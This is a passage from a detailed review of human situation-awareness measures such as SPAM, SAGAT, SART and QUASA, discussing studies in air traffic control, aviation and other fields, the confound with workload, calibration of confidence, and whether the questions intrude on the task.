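In 2008, researchers in California compared SPAM with SART and a SAGAT-style test. The 21 participants, who had never controlled air traffic, learned to use the Air Traffic Scenarios Test, a simple simulator that the US Federal Aviation Administration developed to screen applicants. They steered aircraft to airports or to the edges of a sector, and a new aircraft appeared every 30 seconds. After three days of training, they completed a 20-minute test with each measure, on separate days.

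In the SPAM session, a voice in the participants' headphones said "Ready", and they pressed the space bar when they could take a question. They were asked six questions, a little under three minutes apart. The researchers timed correct answers from the end of the question to the start of the reply, so that longer questions wouldn't add to the response time. At the end of every session, the participants rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire.

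On average, participants answered 3.4 of the six questions correctly (56%) and took 2.7 seconds to answer. In the SAGAT-style test, which came at the end of a session, with the display hidden, they got 35% right. The researchers expected this difference because participants could look at the screen during the SPAM session.

Participants who answered more slowly also let more aircraft get too close to each other, to an airport or to the sector boundary. Latency accounted for 37% of the variation in these violations. The relation depended on workload, and taking this into account explained another 20%. Slower answers went with more violations among people who reported low or moderate workload, but people who reported high workload had few violations whether they answered quickly or slowly. The pattern for collisions was similar but less clear.

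The researchers suspect that people with a high workload neglected the questions to keep up with the traffic. Their latencies would then have reflected workload as well as awareness, even though the researchers had told them not to accept a question until they had time for it. This is plausible, but another explanation is that the people who reported a high workload had so few violations that no measure could have predicted much about them. They may have reported a high workload because they were trying hard to keep aircraft apart.

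At every level of workload, slower answers went with fewer aircraft leaving the sector at the right place, speed and altitude, which suggests that latency still carried some information when people were busy.

None of these relations is secure. Each participant's latency was averaged over only three or four correct answers. The researchers also tested each measure against seven aspects of performance and removed outliers, so a few of the relations could be due to chance.

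The experiment also gave some evidence about the cost of asking questions during the task. In the SART and SAGAT-style sessions the questions came after the traffic had stopped, so those sessions show how people performed without interruptions:

| Average per session | SPAM | SART | SAGAT-style test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total time aircraft waited for acceptance into the sector | 3,545 seconds | 2,557 seconds | 2,491 seconds |
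| Commands issued | 202 | 215 | 216 |
| Aircraft that left correctly | 30.6 | 32.4 | 33.1 |

In sessions with about 40 new aircraft, each aircraft waited roughly 25 seconds longer when participants had to answer SPAM questions. Participants also issued fewer commands and guided fewer aircraft out correctly. Violations and collisions did not clearly increase, which suggests that participants gave up some efficiency but kept the traffic about as safe. Six short questions in 20 minutes were enough to have these effects on novices. Experienced controllers may cope better, and other experiments on live questions have had mixed results.

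Questions could also change behaviour by giving hints. Bacon and Strybel (2013) tested this with student controllers by varying the type of question they asked before unusual traffic events. According to *Online Tools of Situation Awareness*, a summary by California State University, Long Beach (CSULB), the type of question made no difference to how quickly the students noticed these events or to how often aircraft then lost separation. This suggests that hints weren't a problem, but it is weaker evidence about interruption, because comparing types of question can't reveal a disruption that all of them cause.

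### Whether workload can be taken out of the score

Measuring workload separately and correcting for it statistically may not solve Ben's problem, because workload doesn't seem to affect everyone in the same way. In *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024) had people operate unmanned vehicles on a simulated inspection of a space station. They measured workload with a self-rating and a secondary task. Overall, awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose. But for half of the participants, awareness was related to only one of the two workload measures, and for another 30% it was related to neither. Some of this variety may be noise, since correlations for individuals are rarely precise, but a single correction for the whole group would probably still adjust some people's scores too much and others' too little.

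Correcting for workload can also hide a real loss of awareness. If heavy traffic makes Ben forget where the aircraft are, part of his delay in answering comes from that loss. The correction would remove that part too, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the traffic had not harmed his awareness.

Comparisons within one person have the same problem. Strybel and colleagues found that when controllers answered questions about conflicts more slowly than they usually did, more aircraft lost separation. They took this as a sign that SPAM can track changes in a person's awareness from one simulation to the next. The effect was small, explaining about 2% of the variation within individuals, and workload could have produced it. Busy traffic gives a controller less time to answer and creates more chances for aircraft to come too close. Latencies were the only predictors in the analysis, so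 it can't separate the two explanations.

*Using Situation Awareness and Workload to Predict Performance in Submarine Track Management* (2018) makes the workload explanation more credible. Participants in a simulated submarine tracked nearby vessels, rated their workload during the task and answered SAGAT queries. People with higher SAGAT scores performed better overall. But changes in a person's SAGAT score didn't predict how well that person did next, while a rise in their workload rating predicted worse performance. If the same is true in air traffic control, a latency that partly reflects workload could predict a controller's next mistakes without tracking changes in awareness. The comparison isn't exact, because SAGAT may have been too imprecise to detect small changes in what each person knew.

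Both remedies reduce the confound, but neither removes it. The time to accept a question shows roughly how busy the operator was beforehand, but new traffic can arrive while the operator is answering. A workload rating at the end of a session is even cruder, since one number covers 20 minutes of busy and quiet spells. Miles and colleagues did somewhat better by including four workload ratings among the questions in each simulation.

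A better approach is to keep the traffic the same and change only what the controllers know, for instance by giving half of them a fuller briefing at the start. The amount of traffic then couldn't explain a difference in latency between the groups, though the better-informed controllers might also find the traffic easier to handle. Researchers could also mix in a few control questions that need no knowledge of the situation, such as a simple sum. If Ben also takes twice as long as Ana to answer those, his slow answers about the traffic are no evidence that he knows less about it.

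## SART and other self-ratings

Researchers have to write new SAGAT and SPAM questions for each kind of work. SART doesn't need new questions because pilots, train drivers and control-room operators can all rate themselves on the same ten scales, usually in a few minutes after the task.

R. M. Taylor, a researcher at Farnborough in England, developed the technique at the end of the 1980s. In a paper in the proceedings edited by Garland and Endsley, Taylor explains that aircrew had introduced the term "situational awareness" without any formal psychological theory, so it made sense to start from what they meant by it. Test aircrew first described flights on which awareness was high or low, such as a landing in poor weather at an unfamiliar airfield. Fifteen others then compared these descriptions three at a time and named a feature important for awareness that two of the flights shared and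 the third lacked. This produced 44 features, which Taylor reduced to ten based on how often each was named and which ones went together.

Some of these features help or hinder awareness but are not part of it. For example, a pilot can more easily keep track of events at a familiar airfield, but can know the airfield well and still not notice another aircraft on the runway.

### Ten ratings and one score

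The operator rates each item from 1 (low) to 7 (high). The items fall into three groups:

| Group | What the operator rates | Range of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Demand on attention | How likely the situation is to change suddenly, how complicated it is, and how many things in it are changing | 3 to 21 |
| Supply of attention | Alertness, concentration, how widely attention is spread, and spare mental capacity | 4 to 28 |
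| Understanding | The amount of information received, its quality, and familiarity with the situation | 3 to 21 |

The overall score is:

SART = understanding − (demand − supply)

The lowest possible score is 3 − (21 − 4), or −14, and the highest is 21 − (3 − 28), or 46.

Taylor gives understanding the central role because awareness depends mainly on knowing how the important things in a situation relate to each other. Operators use attention to keep that knowledge up to date. The score goes up when they have more attention available than the situation demands, because they can follow changes as they happen, and goes down when they have too little to keep up.

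Taylor's version uses the average rating in each group instead of the total, which gives a range of −5 to 13. Supply has four items and the other groups have three, so supply counts for more when researchers add up the ratings. An operator who totals five points more than a colleague on supply and four points less on understanding, with equal demand ratings, gets a higher overall score using totals but a slightly lower one using averages. Readers therefore need to know which version each study used before comparing scores across studies.

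SART also has a short form, in which operators give one rating each for demand, supply and understanding. It is quicker, but a low rating for understanding doesn't show whether the operator had too little information or poor information. The longest version has 14 scales. According to *Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART)*, a guide to the method, these are the ten items, the three overall ratings and one direct question, "How good is your awareness of the situation?"

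### How workload gets into the score

Suppose two controllers, Maya and Tom, give the same ratings for understanding, which total 15, and for supply, which total 18. Maya has light traffic and rates each of the three demand items 2, for a total of 6. Tom has heavy traffic and rates each one 6, for a total of 18.

- Maya's score is 15 − (6 − 18) = 27.
- Tom's score is 15 − (18 − 18) = 15.

The two controllers' scores differ by 12 points, a fifth of the range, although they rate their understanding of the traffic equally. A new display that made the traffic feel simpler could raise SART scores in the same way without giving controllers any new information.

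In practice, Tom's supply ratings would probably differ from Maya's too. He would have less spare capacity, which would lower his score further, but he might also be more alert and concentrate harder, which would raise it. Greater alertness and concentration may explain why SART scores rose with workload on the NASA Task Load Index in studies that Moens and colleagues report, even though the formula subtracts demand.

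The demand items can also raise a person's score when they have missed something. A controller who hasn't noticed that two aircraft are converging may think the traffic is simple and stable. If that controller rates each demand item two points lower than a colleague who has seen the conflict, the oversight adds six points to the score.

Endsley and others have criticised SART for mixing awareness with workload. Taylor replies that aircrew consider attention part of awareness, and that it is circular to define awareness as knowledge alone and then accept only evidence that fits this definition. The disagreement is partly about definitions. Salmon et al., in *Measuring Situation Awareness in Complex Systems*, point out that each measure tends to follow a particular model, with SAGAT based on Endsley's three levels and SART on Taylor's broader view.

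Taylor's reply reasonably defends the broader concept, but it doesn't help a designer who needs to know whether a display gave controllers more knowledge or only reduced their workload. Reporting the three groups of ratings separately would help, and Taylor notes that SART allows this. Maya and Tom would then have equal scores for understanding but very different scores for demand.

Taylor also concedes that the formula is "highly simplistic" and may need revision for very low workload, when people get bored and stop paying attention. A controller on a quiet night shift could rate every demand item 1 and get a high score while barely watching the screen.

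### Other scales, and why researchers like them

The Crew Awareness Rating Scale (CARS), which Barry McGuinness and a colleague described in 2000, is closer to Endsley's model. Operators rate how well they perceived what was happening, understood it, anticipated what would come next, and combined all this with what they had to do. They then rate how much effort each of these took, so workload is rated separately. The Mission Awareness Rating Scale (MARS) adapts CARS for soldiers on field exercises, who rate how well they could identify, understand and predict the events that mattered to their mission. The Low-Event Task Subjective Situation Awareness technique is for work in which little happens for long stretches, such as driving a train.

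Self-ratings are popular because they are cheap and easy to use and don't interrupt the task. A researcher can't freeze a real flight or a field exercise, but can hand out a form afterwards. Self-ratings also don't require a ground truth, which can be very hard to establish outside a simulator. Moens and colleagues found that researchers had used them with health workers, athletes, construction workers and cybersecurity staff, in real work as well as in simulations.

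SART spread beyond aviation partly because its items don't mention aircraft. McGuinness complained that the items weren't in plain English, and Taylor answered that their generality makes them widely usable. But a designer can learn little from such general items about what to fix. If controllers rate information quality 3, the problem could be the altitude labels, the weather map or the radio.

### Do self-ratings measure confidence?

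The main objection to self-ratings is that people can't report what they don't know they have missed. Endsley gives the example of a fighter pilot who feels perfectly aware but doesn't know that an enemy aircraft is behind him. If he found out, his rating would go down even though he would know more.

Experts may instead rate their own awareness too low. According to the guide to SART, they aren't always conscious of the information they use. An experienced controller, for example, may act on a pattern in the traffic without being able to say what it was.

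Ratings made after a task can also be influenced by its outcome. Endsley warned that pilots would tend to report good awareness after a successful mission, whether they succeeded through awareness or luck. The controller with the blocked radio might give a low rating after the near miss, while the lucky colleague who noticed nothing might give a high one. Researchers can reduce this problem by collecting ratings during the task or before people learn the outcome, but that doesn't help people notice what they have missed.

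Endsley concluded in 1995 that self-ratings most likely show how confident people are in their awareness. *A Comparative Analysis of SAGAT and SART for Evaluations of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, Selcon, Hardiman and Croft, 1998) compared the two measures in a study of displays. SART scores correlated with people's confidence in their awareness but not with their SAGAT scores.

SART's correlation with confidence doesn't by itself make it a poor measure, since people who know what is going on have good reason to feel confident. But if their confidence had been well founded, SART should have correlated with SAGAT too. One study could miss this correlation by chance, especially if the SAGAT scores were noisy, but most later comparisons have also found none, including those with SACRI, the control-room version of SAGAT.

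### People act on what they think they know

Self-ratings may still be useful even if they measure confidence. Endsley and her colleagues pointed out in the 1998 study that people's beliefs about their own awareness may determine how they act. A controller who isn't sure whether a pilot heard an instruction will probably repeat it. One who is wrongly sure will move on to the next aircraft and may not notice the mistake until it is too late to correct. Too little confidence can also cause problems, because a controller who knows the traffic well but keeps checking it has less time for anything else.

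Edgar, Catherwood and colleagues (2017), in *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness (QASA)*, suggest that differences in confidence may help to explain why awareness scores are often hard to link to performance. Two people with equal knowledge may make different decisions because one of them doesn't trust what they know. Confidence is therefore worth measuring, but it can't replace a test of knowledge, because a high rating is reassuring if the person knows the situation and worrying if they don't.

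### Measuring knowledge and confidence together

In *Quantitative Analysis of Situational Awareness (QUASA)* (2004), McGuinness, who worked at the defence company BAE Systems, combined true/false queries with self-ratings. Operators read statements about the situation, such as "A column of enemy tanks is now leaving the city." They mark each one true or false and rate how confident they are in that answer.

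The researcher can then check the operators' calibration, which is the match between how sure they are and how often they are right. A simple measure is average confidence minus the percentage of correct answers. A positive result means overconfidence and a negative one means underconfidence.

Suppose three controllers each judge whether 20 statements are true or false. For each answer, they say they are either 90% sure or guessing, which counts as 50% because a guess is right half the time.

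| Controller | Correct when 90% sure | Correct when guessing | Total correct | Average confidence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nina | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Omar | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Pia | 14 of 20 | no guesses | 70% | 90% | +20 points |

A test of knowledge alone would give all three the same score. The last column shows that Pia is overconfident, but it makes Omar look as well calibrated as Nina. Omar's confidence is actually no guide to which of his answers to trust, because he is right just as often when he guesses.

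To detect this, McGuinness proposed treating confidence as a signal detection task, in which operators try to tell their right answers from their wrong ones. Nina was sure of 9 of her 14 right answers (64%) but only 1 of her 6 wrong ones (17%). Omar was sure of half of his right answers and half of his wrong ones.

McGuinness describes research by Lee and colleagues in which drivers answered questions with two options, such as one about their current speed, and said how sure they were. Older drivers were right slightly less often than younger ones, but they were clearly overconfident, while younger drivers were better calibrated. A self-rating alone could have hidden the older drivers' lower accuracy.

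### QUASA in a military exercise

In February 2003, researchers used QUASA in a multinational exercise in which teams from five nations worked online on a fictional crisis. Every two hours, the 58 players judged five statements. Half of all the statements were true. To make sure the wording didn't give the answers away, the researchers first asked people who knew nothing about the scenario to guess which statements were true.

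All five teams were right about 71% of the time. Team A recognised 81% of the true statements, compared with an average of 68% for the others, because its members were more inclined to answer "true", not because they were better informed. They also accepted 45% of the false statements, more than any other team, and were about as good as everyone else at telling true from false.

Team A was also the least confident. McGuinness converted the five confidence options, from "very low" to "very high", into numbers and subtracted the share of correct answers. By this measure, every team was underconfident, team A by 26 percentage points and the two best-calibrated teams by seven and eight.

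The choice of scale probably exaggerated team A's underconfidence. If the team was right about 71% of the time and underconfident by 26 points, its average confidence was about 45%, below the 50% accuracy expected from guessing. The players had instructions to mark "very low" when they guessed, so that option should count as 50%. If the options ran in equal steps from 50% to 100%, team A would be within about five points of perfect calibration, and the two teams that looked best calibrated would be overconfident by roughly five to ten points. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking for confidence as a percentage.

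Moens and colleagues compared SART with QUASA directly and report that people with higher SART scores were more confident in their QUASA answers but got fewer of them right. This result supports Endsley's interpretation more strongly than a lack of correlation would, but it comes from a single study.

### QASA and the tendency to say "true"

Edgar and colleagues use a closely related method they call QASA, whose statistics make fewer assumptions about the data. It measures actual awareness with A', the statistic SACRI also uses, and perceived awareness as the average confidence rating. It also measures the tendency to accept or reject statements, which they call bias. This is separate from overconfidence, since a person can reject nearly every statement and be very sure of those answers.

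The method depends on false statements that are wrong by the right amount. Edgar and colleagues suggest that if a pilot ought to know the aircraft's height to within 50 metres, a false statement could be 51 metres out. A much bigger error might be too easy to spot, while a smaller one would penalise pilots who know the height well enough.

The researchers tried out 42 statements about a simulated factory fire on 35 firefighters. One statement was that the factory had an asbestos roof, which matters because asbestos can cause contamination and affects whether crews can collapse the roof. Only about 10% of the firefighters gave the expected answer to a statement that there was "only a small amount of storage". Guessing would have produced about 50%, so the firefighters had probably understood "small" differently from the officer who wrote it. The researchers removed this statement and ten others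 that experts had disagreed about or thought unimportant. They recommend using at least 20 statements, because with fewer, a few answers can change the results a lot.

Edgar and colleagues also tested whether confidence follows awareness when awareness suddenly drops. In one experiment, people looked at abstract images, decided whether each belonged to a target category, and rated their confidence. They learned after every answer whether they were right. Halfway through, the researchers changed the category without telling the participants. Accuracy fell sharply, and confidence fell shortly afterwards.

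In a second experiment, participants looked at street photographs and decided whether the person in each was a potential threat. The right answer depended only on whether the person was carrying a bag, and the researchers reversed the rule halfway through. Accuracy fell again, but this time confidence hardly changed. Edgar and colleagues suggest that the mention of terrorism led participants to rely on their own ideas of what a terrorist looks like, which made them feel sure of their answers regardless of the feedback.

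Both experiments tested how well people learned a rule, which is simpler than keeping track of a changing situation. The researchers left out people who hadn't learned the first rule, including 17 of the 42 in the second experiment, so the results may not apply to people who were confused from the start. But the conditions were unusually good for accurate self-ratings, because people found out immediately whether each answer was right. Operators seldom get such feedback at work, so their confidence may take even longer to fall after they lose awareness.

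## Whether the questions disturb the task

Operators usually fill in SART after the work is over, so it can't change what they have just done. SAGAT and SPAM questions come while operators still have work to do, so they may change what the operators know, how well they perform, or both.

Questions can disturb the task in four ways. The interruption may make a controller lose track of the traffic. Expecting a question may lead the controller to memorise altitudes that they would normally just look up, even if no question comes. A question can alert the controller to something they had missed. And if the traffic keeps moving, answering is a second task that competes with controlling it.

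| | SAGAT | SPAM | SART after the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interruption | The task stops, and people must find their place again | Attention leaves the task for a few seconds | None |
| Expectation | People may memorise the display in case it goes blank | People may hold back while they wait for the next question | Possible once people know the form |
| Cues | A question may point to something they missed | The same, and they can check the display at once | Slight, because the items are so general |
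| Second task | None, because the task has stopped | Yes | None |

Some of these effects help people and others hinder them. A question might prevent one near miss by alerting the controller to it and cause another by distracting the controller. The number of near misses would then stay the same, even though the question had disturbed the task.

### Stopping fighter pilots

Endsley's *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995) reports two experiments on freezes. One tested memory by measuring how long after the screen went blank people could still answer accurately. In the other, Endsley stopped the simulation up to three times in 15 minutes, for up to two minutes each time, and found no ill effect on performance.

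Freezes might still disturb the task if expecting one changes how people work. Endsley tested this in another study, published in the proceedings edited by Garland and Endsley. Six former fighter pilots, averaging about 2,800 flying hours, each flew a simulated mission alone against four computer-controlled enemies. They aimed to shoot down as many as possible and survive.

In a third of the trials, the pilots knew that there would be no freeze. In the rest, they knew that there might be one, and in half of those the simulation stopped once, at a random moment, for two minutes. Each pilot flew five trials of each of the three kinds in random order, for a total of 90 trials. This design separates two of the four effects. Comparing the two kinds of trial without a freeze shows the effect of expecting that one might happen, and comparing the two kinds in which pilots knew a freeze was possible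 shows the effect of the freeze itself.

Endsley found no significant difference between conditions in how many enemy aircraft the pilots shot down, F(2, 87) = 0.15, p = 0.86, or in how often they were shot down themselves, F(2, 87) = 1.53, p = 0.22. F compares the variation between conditions with the variation within them. It is usually around 1 when the conditions make no difference, and a significant result here required about 3.1. The pilots were shot down slightly more often when they expected a freeze that never came. They said afterwards that knowing whether to expect one had not mattered to them.

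Endsley concluded that SAGAT doesn't intrude on performance. The study is weak evidence for this, because it could easily have missed a serious effect. Suppose pilots were normally shot down in 30% of trials and freezes raised this to 50%. With 30 trials with freezes and 30 without, a comparison would miss the difference about two times in three.

That calculation is also generous because, like Endsley's analysis, it treats every trial as independent. The 87 in the F values is the 90 trials minus the three conditions. Comparing each pilot's averages in the three conditions would have given 10 instead. Treating trials as independent could have hidden a real effect here, because the analysis counted differences in skill between pilots as noise. Every pilot flew in every condition, so the analysis could have compared each pilot's results across conditions.

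A sample of six pilots could also miss those who react badly to a freeze. If a quarter of all pilots did, a group of six would include none of them about 18% of the time. Because each pilot flew all three kinds of trial in mixed order, any habit of memorising the display for SAGAT could also have carried over into the trials with no freeze. The comparison would then show no effect of expecting a freeze, even if that expectation had changed how the pilots flew in every trial.

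Kills and losses are crude measures, too. A pilot might spend more time studying the fuel gauge in case a question about it came up, and still win the same number of fights.

### Pausing the task and hiding the display

Unlike SPAM, SAGAT pauses the task and hides the display. If one method disturbs people more than the other, a simple comparison of the two can't show which difference is responsible.

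One experiment with simulated air traffic varied the two features separately. Both affected the operators' awareness and workload, but how much depended on the question. Hiding the display harmed answers about particular aircraft more than answers about the traffic in general. The researchers took this as a sign that operators rely on the screen for details instead of trying to remember them.

People may have answered worse with a blank screen because they couldn't look up what they had never memorised, so the poorer answers aren't clear evidence that the blank screen disturbs them. The effect on workload is harder to dismiss. It suggests that both methods affect the task, and that researchers can't remove the problem just by choosing between a pause and a live display.

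Loft, Bowden and colleagues (2015), in *Situation Awareness Measures for Simulated Submarine Track Management*, tested SAGAT and SPAM on people who followed nearby vessels on a tactical display and a sonar display. Defence researchers had become interested in SPAM because it would let them measure awareness in field exercises without pausing a submarine. Loft and his colleagues found that SPAM didn't disrupt the task. SAGAT marginally increased participants' workload ratings but didn't impair their performance.

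This is the opposite of what one would expect from the second-task problem. One possible reason is that vessels usually move much more slowly than airliners, so a few seconds spent on a question may barely disrupt a submarine operator's work, while the operator still has to get reoriented after a freeze. If that is right, researchers shouldn't assume that a method that is harmless in one job will be harmless in another.

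### Questions while the traffic keeps moving

Most of the evidence on SPAM comes from air traffic control. In 2006, Durso and two colleagues asked people a question every two and a half to three minutes while they handled simulated traffic. They found no significant effect on delays or errors, although the averages were all slightly worse with questions. But the later California experiment with 21 novices found that SPAM made them less efficient.

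Russell Pierce, who had worked on the California experiment, then studied what happens in the seconds around each question. *The Effect of Situation Presence Assessment Method (SPAM) on Air Traffic Control* (Zhang, 2016) describes his 2012 study. Pierce used the same simple simulator, again with people who had never controlled traffic. All the questions were spoken because participants were already busy watching the traffic, and written questions would probably have intruded more.

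Pierce counted the commands that participants gave to aircraft in seven-second intervals, from 21 seconds before each "Ready" signal to 21 seconds after it. For the first seven seconds after the signal, they gave about as many commands as in sessions without questions. They gave significantly fewer over the next 14 seconds, and the fewest between seven and 14 seconds after the signal. They also guided fewer aircraft out correctly over the whole session.

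The dip probably coincides with the time people spent listening to and answering the question. Merely postponing commands by a few seconds would hardly matter, but the effect on aircraft guided out correctly suggests that people didn't fully catch up.

Zhang, a master's student at Arizona State University, repeated the test under more realistic conditions. The 16 participants were air traffic management students who had taken a course in controlling aircraft between airports. They spoke their instructions to someone playing the pilots, whereas Pierce's participants had clicked buttons. Each student handled two 15-minute scenarios with 14 aircraft, one with four SPAM questions and one without, and Zhang balanced the order.

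| | Without questions | With SPAM | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time an aircraft spent in the sector | 771.3 seconds | 774.0 seconds | 0.13 |
| Errors, such as aircraft too close together or radio mistakes | 2.69 | 2.75 | 0.90 |
| Overall workload rating | 48.2 | 53.5 | 0.07 |
| Mental demand (0 to 20) | 10.8 | 12.3 | 0.05 |

The questions made almost no difference to errors or the flow of traffic. The rise in mental demand just missed significance (p = 0.051), and the rise in overall workload was close to significant. With only 16 students, these results are a reason for caution and don't show that the questions were harmless.

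Students also issued fewer commands in the scenario with questions, F(1, 15) = 6.11, p = 0.026. That difference is for two minutes combined, the minute before each "Ready" signal and the minute after it, excluding the time spent on the question and answer. Zhang concludes that performance got worse straight after the questions, but the evidence for that is weaker, because the dip shown in a graph of the results wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.15).

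If this reduction is real, the interruptions may have caused only part of it. The questions came about every three minutes, so students may also have held back because they expected the next one. Fewer commands may not mean worse control, since a student who plans well can keep aircraft apart with fewer of them, and these students made hardly any more errors.

### Harder questions do more harm

How much a live question disturbs the task also depends on what the question is about. In the 2026 experiment on SPAM, 50 psychology students new to air traffic control worked through two 16-minute scenarios. In the first scenario, one group got no questions, while the other groups got questions about perception, comprehension or projection, or a mixture of all three. The researcher called every two minutes with three yes-or-no questions.

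In this first scenario, the group without questions let the fewest pairs of aircraft come too close together. The group with projection questions let the most, and took the longest to answer. Workload ratings did not differ reliably between the groups, so researchers relying on those ratings alone could have missed the harm.

The result also helps to separate the effect of hints in the questions from the effect of answering them as a second task. Some questions about the future were about whether conflicts were coming. The students who got questions about the future prevented the fewest conflicts, when they should have prevented the most if the questions had worked mainly as hints. Working out the answers therefore hurt their performance more than any hints helped it. This agrees with Bacon and Strybel's earlier finding that hints in SPAM questions made little difference.

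In the second scenario, everyone got the mixture of questions. The students who had faced comprehension or projection questions had significantly fewer conflicts than before. Practice probably helped, and for the projection group the questions had also become easier. Students getting questions for the first time reported a higher workload, and their conflicts increased, though not significantly (p = 0.09). They had as much practice as the others, so the new questions may have cancelled out the benefit of practice.

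The questions had little lasting effect. Students who had started with projection questions kept answering slowly, perhaps because they were used to checking the display carefully, but the groups no longer differed reliably in conflicts. The researchers therefore still consider SPAM usable.

Their schedule was unusually demanding. Complete beginners were asked 21 questions in 16 minutes, while Zhang's students, who had some training, were asked four in 15 minutes. The calls also came at fixed times, so participants could have waited for them. The experiment shows that live questions can do harm, but the harm would probably be smaller with experienced controllers and fewer questions.

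How the researcher delivers a question also affects how much it disturbs the task. Shelton, Kinston and colleagues (2013), in *Real-time situation awareness assessment in critical illness management*, tried SPAM with final-year medical students who were treating simulated patients. Telephone calls tended to break the flow of the scenario. Questions asked in person did not, but the students found it hard to tell them from the rest of the conversation. The team settled on a handheld device that showed the questions and timed the answers. They judged the disruption from videotapes, which are better evidence of how smoothly the scenario ran than of whether the patients got worse care.

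Asking questions by telephone may suit controllers but be a poor choice for a doctor at a bedside. However, if questions blend perfectly into the work, people may not realise they are supposed to answer quickly.

### Why reviews disagree about SAGAT

In a 2021 meta-analysis by Endsley, none of the 11 studies that checked SAGAT for harm to performance or workload found any, but six of the 15 that checked SPAM did.

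Other reviewers call SAGAT intrusive, including Cheng and Esmaeili, whose 2024 review of research on construction work cites a study in which SPAM intruded less. In health care, Cooper and colleagues warned in 2013 that freezes may harm performance and alter awareness.

Both views can be right because the reviewers mean different things by "intrusive". Endsley's count covers performance and workload in simulations. Zhang describes a 2000 study by Endsley and three colleagues in which ten controllers rated SAGAT as more intrusive than SPAM. Those ratings don't contradict the count, since a controller may resent a blank screen and still handle the traffic just as well when it comes back.

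Other critics object to using SAGAT during real work. Surgeons cannot freeze an operation to answer questions, so the method is too disruptive for an operating theatre, regardless of its effects in a simulator. A freeze can also change awareness without changing performance. An air traffic controller might use a two-minute freeze to think about the traffic, or might scan every aircraft again when the display returns. Their next answers would then be better than without the first freeze, even if their performance, measured by the distance between aircraft, stayed the same.

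Endsley developed SAGAT, so readers may want to know how much the count of 11 studies without harm shows, even taken at face value. It is much better evidence than one study of six pilots. If freezes did enough damage for each study to have a 35% chance of detecting it, about the chance in the example of pilots shot down in 50% of trials, all 11 would miss it only about 1% of the time. If the damage were slighter and each study had a 10% chance of detecting it, all 11 would miss it 31% of the time. Serious harm from freezes is therefore unlikely, at least in the kinds of simulation that researchers have tried, but slight harm remains quite possible. A marginal rise in workload, such as the one that Loft and colleagues found, could easily be counted as no harm.

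The difference between the methods is also fairly convincing. If SAGAT and SPAM were equally likely to cause detectable harm, a split as uneven as none in 11 and six in 15 would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. However, the studies used different tasks, people and numbers of questions, so the risk in any particular SPAM study isn't simply 40%. Asking experienced controllers four simple questions is less risky than asking beginners 21 hard ones.

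### Running some trials without questions

Because the harm varies so much, researchers should check for it in their own studies. Endsley's advice to run half of the trials without freezes works for SPAM too. The same participants should do both kinds of trial, in a balanced order, so that differences in skill and practice don't distort the comparison.

The effects this check can detect depend on what participants are told beforehand. If they never know whether questions are coming, the comparison shows the effect of the questions but not of expecting them. Adding some trials in which they know there will be no questions, as in the fighter-pilot study, lets researchers measure both effects. For SPAM, researchers can also have participants repeat spoken words in some sessions, as Pierce did. This takes up attention but gives no hints about the traffic. If repeating words does as much harm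 as answering questions, the harm probably comes from having a second task.

Researchers should also report how much harm their results can rule out, not just that they found no significant difference. Suppose 16 controllers guide the same average number of aircraft through a sector with and without questions, and the differences for individual controllers have a standard deviation of four aircraft. The 95% confidence interval for the average difference then runs from about two aircraft fewer with questions to two more. With six controllers, it runs from about four fewer to four more. If losing three aircraft would matter, only the larger study's interval excludes a loss of that size.

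A study that compares two displays needs trials without questions for both, because the questions may disturb the task more with one display than with the other. Suppose controllers guide 30 aircraft through the sector with the old display and 31 with the new one. Live questions might reduce that number by three with the old display, which already takes up most of their attention, but by only one with the new display. In trials with questions, the totals would be 27 and 30. The new display would seem to let controllers guide three more aircraft, although the difference in ordinary work is only one.

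## Whether the questions test memory or awareness

A freeze can produce a misleading score even if it does not disrupt the task. Skilled operators often look up information on the display when they need it instead of memorizing it, but SAGAT requires them to answer from memory. Critics conclude that people who are aware of the situation can still score low because they have poor memory or sensibly rely on the display.

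### A forgotten call sign

Suppose an air traffic controller is asked for a northbound airliner's call sign and can't remember it, but knows where the aircraft is and that it will soon cross another one's path. The controller would normally find the call sign on the screen in a second, so failing to remember it is no evidence that they were losing track of the traffic.

The objection is much weaker if the controller can't say which aircraft are about to conflict. Controllers look up a call sign because they need to speak to the pilot, but they have no such prompt to look into a conflict they don't suspect. The screen shows everything they would need to work it out, but this does them little good until they notice the conflict, perhaps on their next routine scan.

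Altitudes fall in between. A controller may read two labels, see that the aircraft are 2,000 feet apart, and remember only that the pair is safe. The controller would then get both altitudes wrong if asked for them, but would correctly answer whether the aircraft conflict. Endsley and Rodgers's list of what controllers need to know doesn't settle which query is fairer, because controllers can safely leave some of that information on the screen.

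### Knowing where to look

Durso designed SPAM so that looking things up would count as awareness, and Chiappe, Strybel and Vu later built a theory around the same idea. In *A Situated Approach to the Understanding of Dynamic Situations* (2015), they distinguish between an operator who stores the information itself and one who leaves it in the world but remembers where it is and can get at it quickly. They count both as kinds of awareness.

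According to *A Situated Approach to Situation Awareness (SA)*, a summary by CHAAT, the Long Beach research centre that developed the theory, operators remember roughly what is around them and where, rather than building a detailed and stable picture of the world in their heads, which would take much more effort. The controller who forgot the call sign has this kind of knowledge. The theory differs from the view that awareness belongs to the whole system of people and tools, because the operator still has to know where the information is.

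If the theory is right, better equipment could lower SAGAT scores. *Situation awareness based on eye movements in relation to the task environment* (De Winter, Eisma and colleagues, 2018) describes a 2009 study by Walker and colleagues in which people in different places planned a task together by voice alone, by video or over a data link. SAGAT scores fell as communication got richer, so anyone choosing equipment by those scores would have chosen voice alone. Stanton and colleagues attributed the result to people having less to remember when their equipment holds the information.

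That explanation is plausible, but the scores alone can't confirm it. Richer communication may have distracted people, so that they did know less. To find out which explanation is right, researchers would need to ask the same questions with the equipment in view, or check which groups planned better. The low scores could matter even if the first explanation is right, because people who had relied on the data link might cope worse if it failed than people who had only ever had voice. A test with everything hidden is a reasonable way to measure that risk.

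### Endsley's replies

Endsley replies that operators can use only the information they have in mind. A controller can't compare two altitudes, for example, without having both in mind. This is true, but the controller needs them in mind only while comparing them, and may have forgotten them by the time the screen goes blank.

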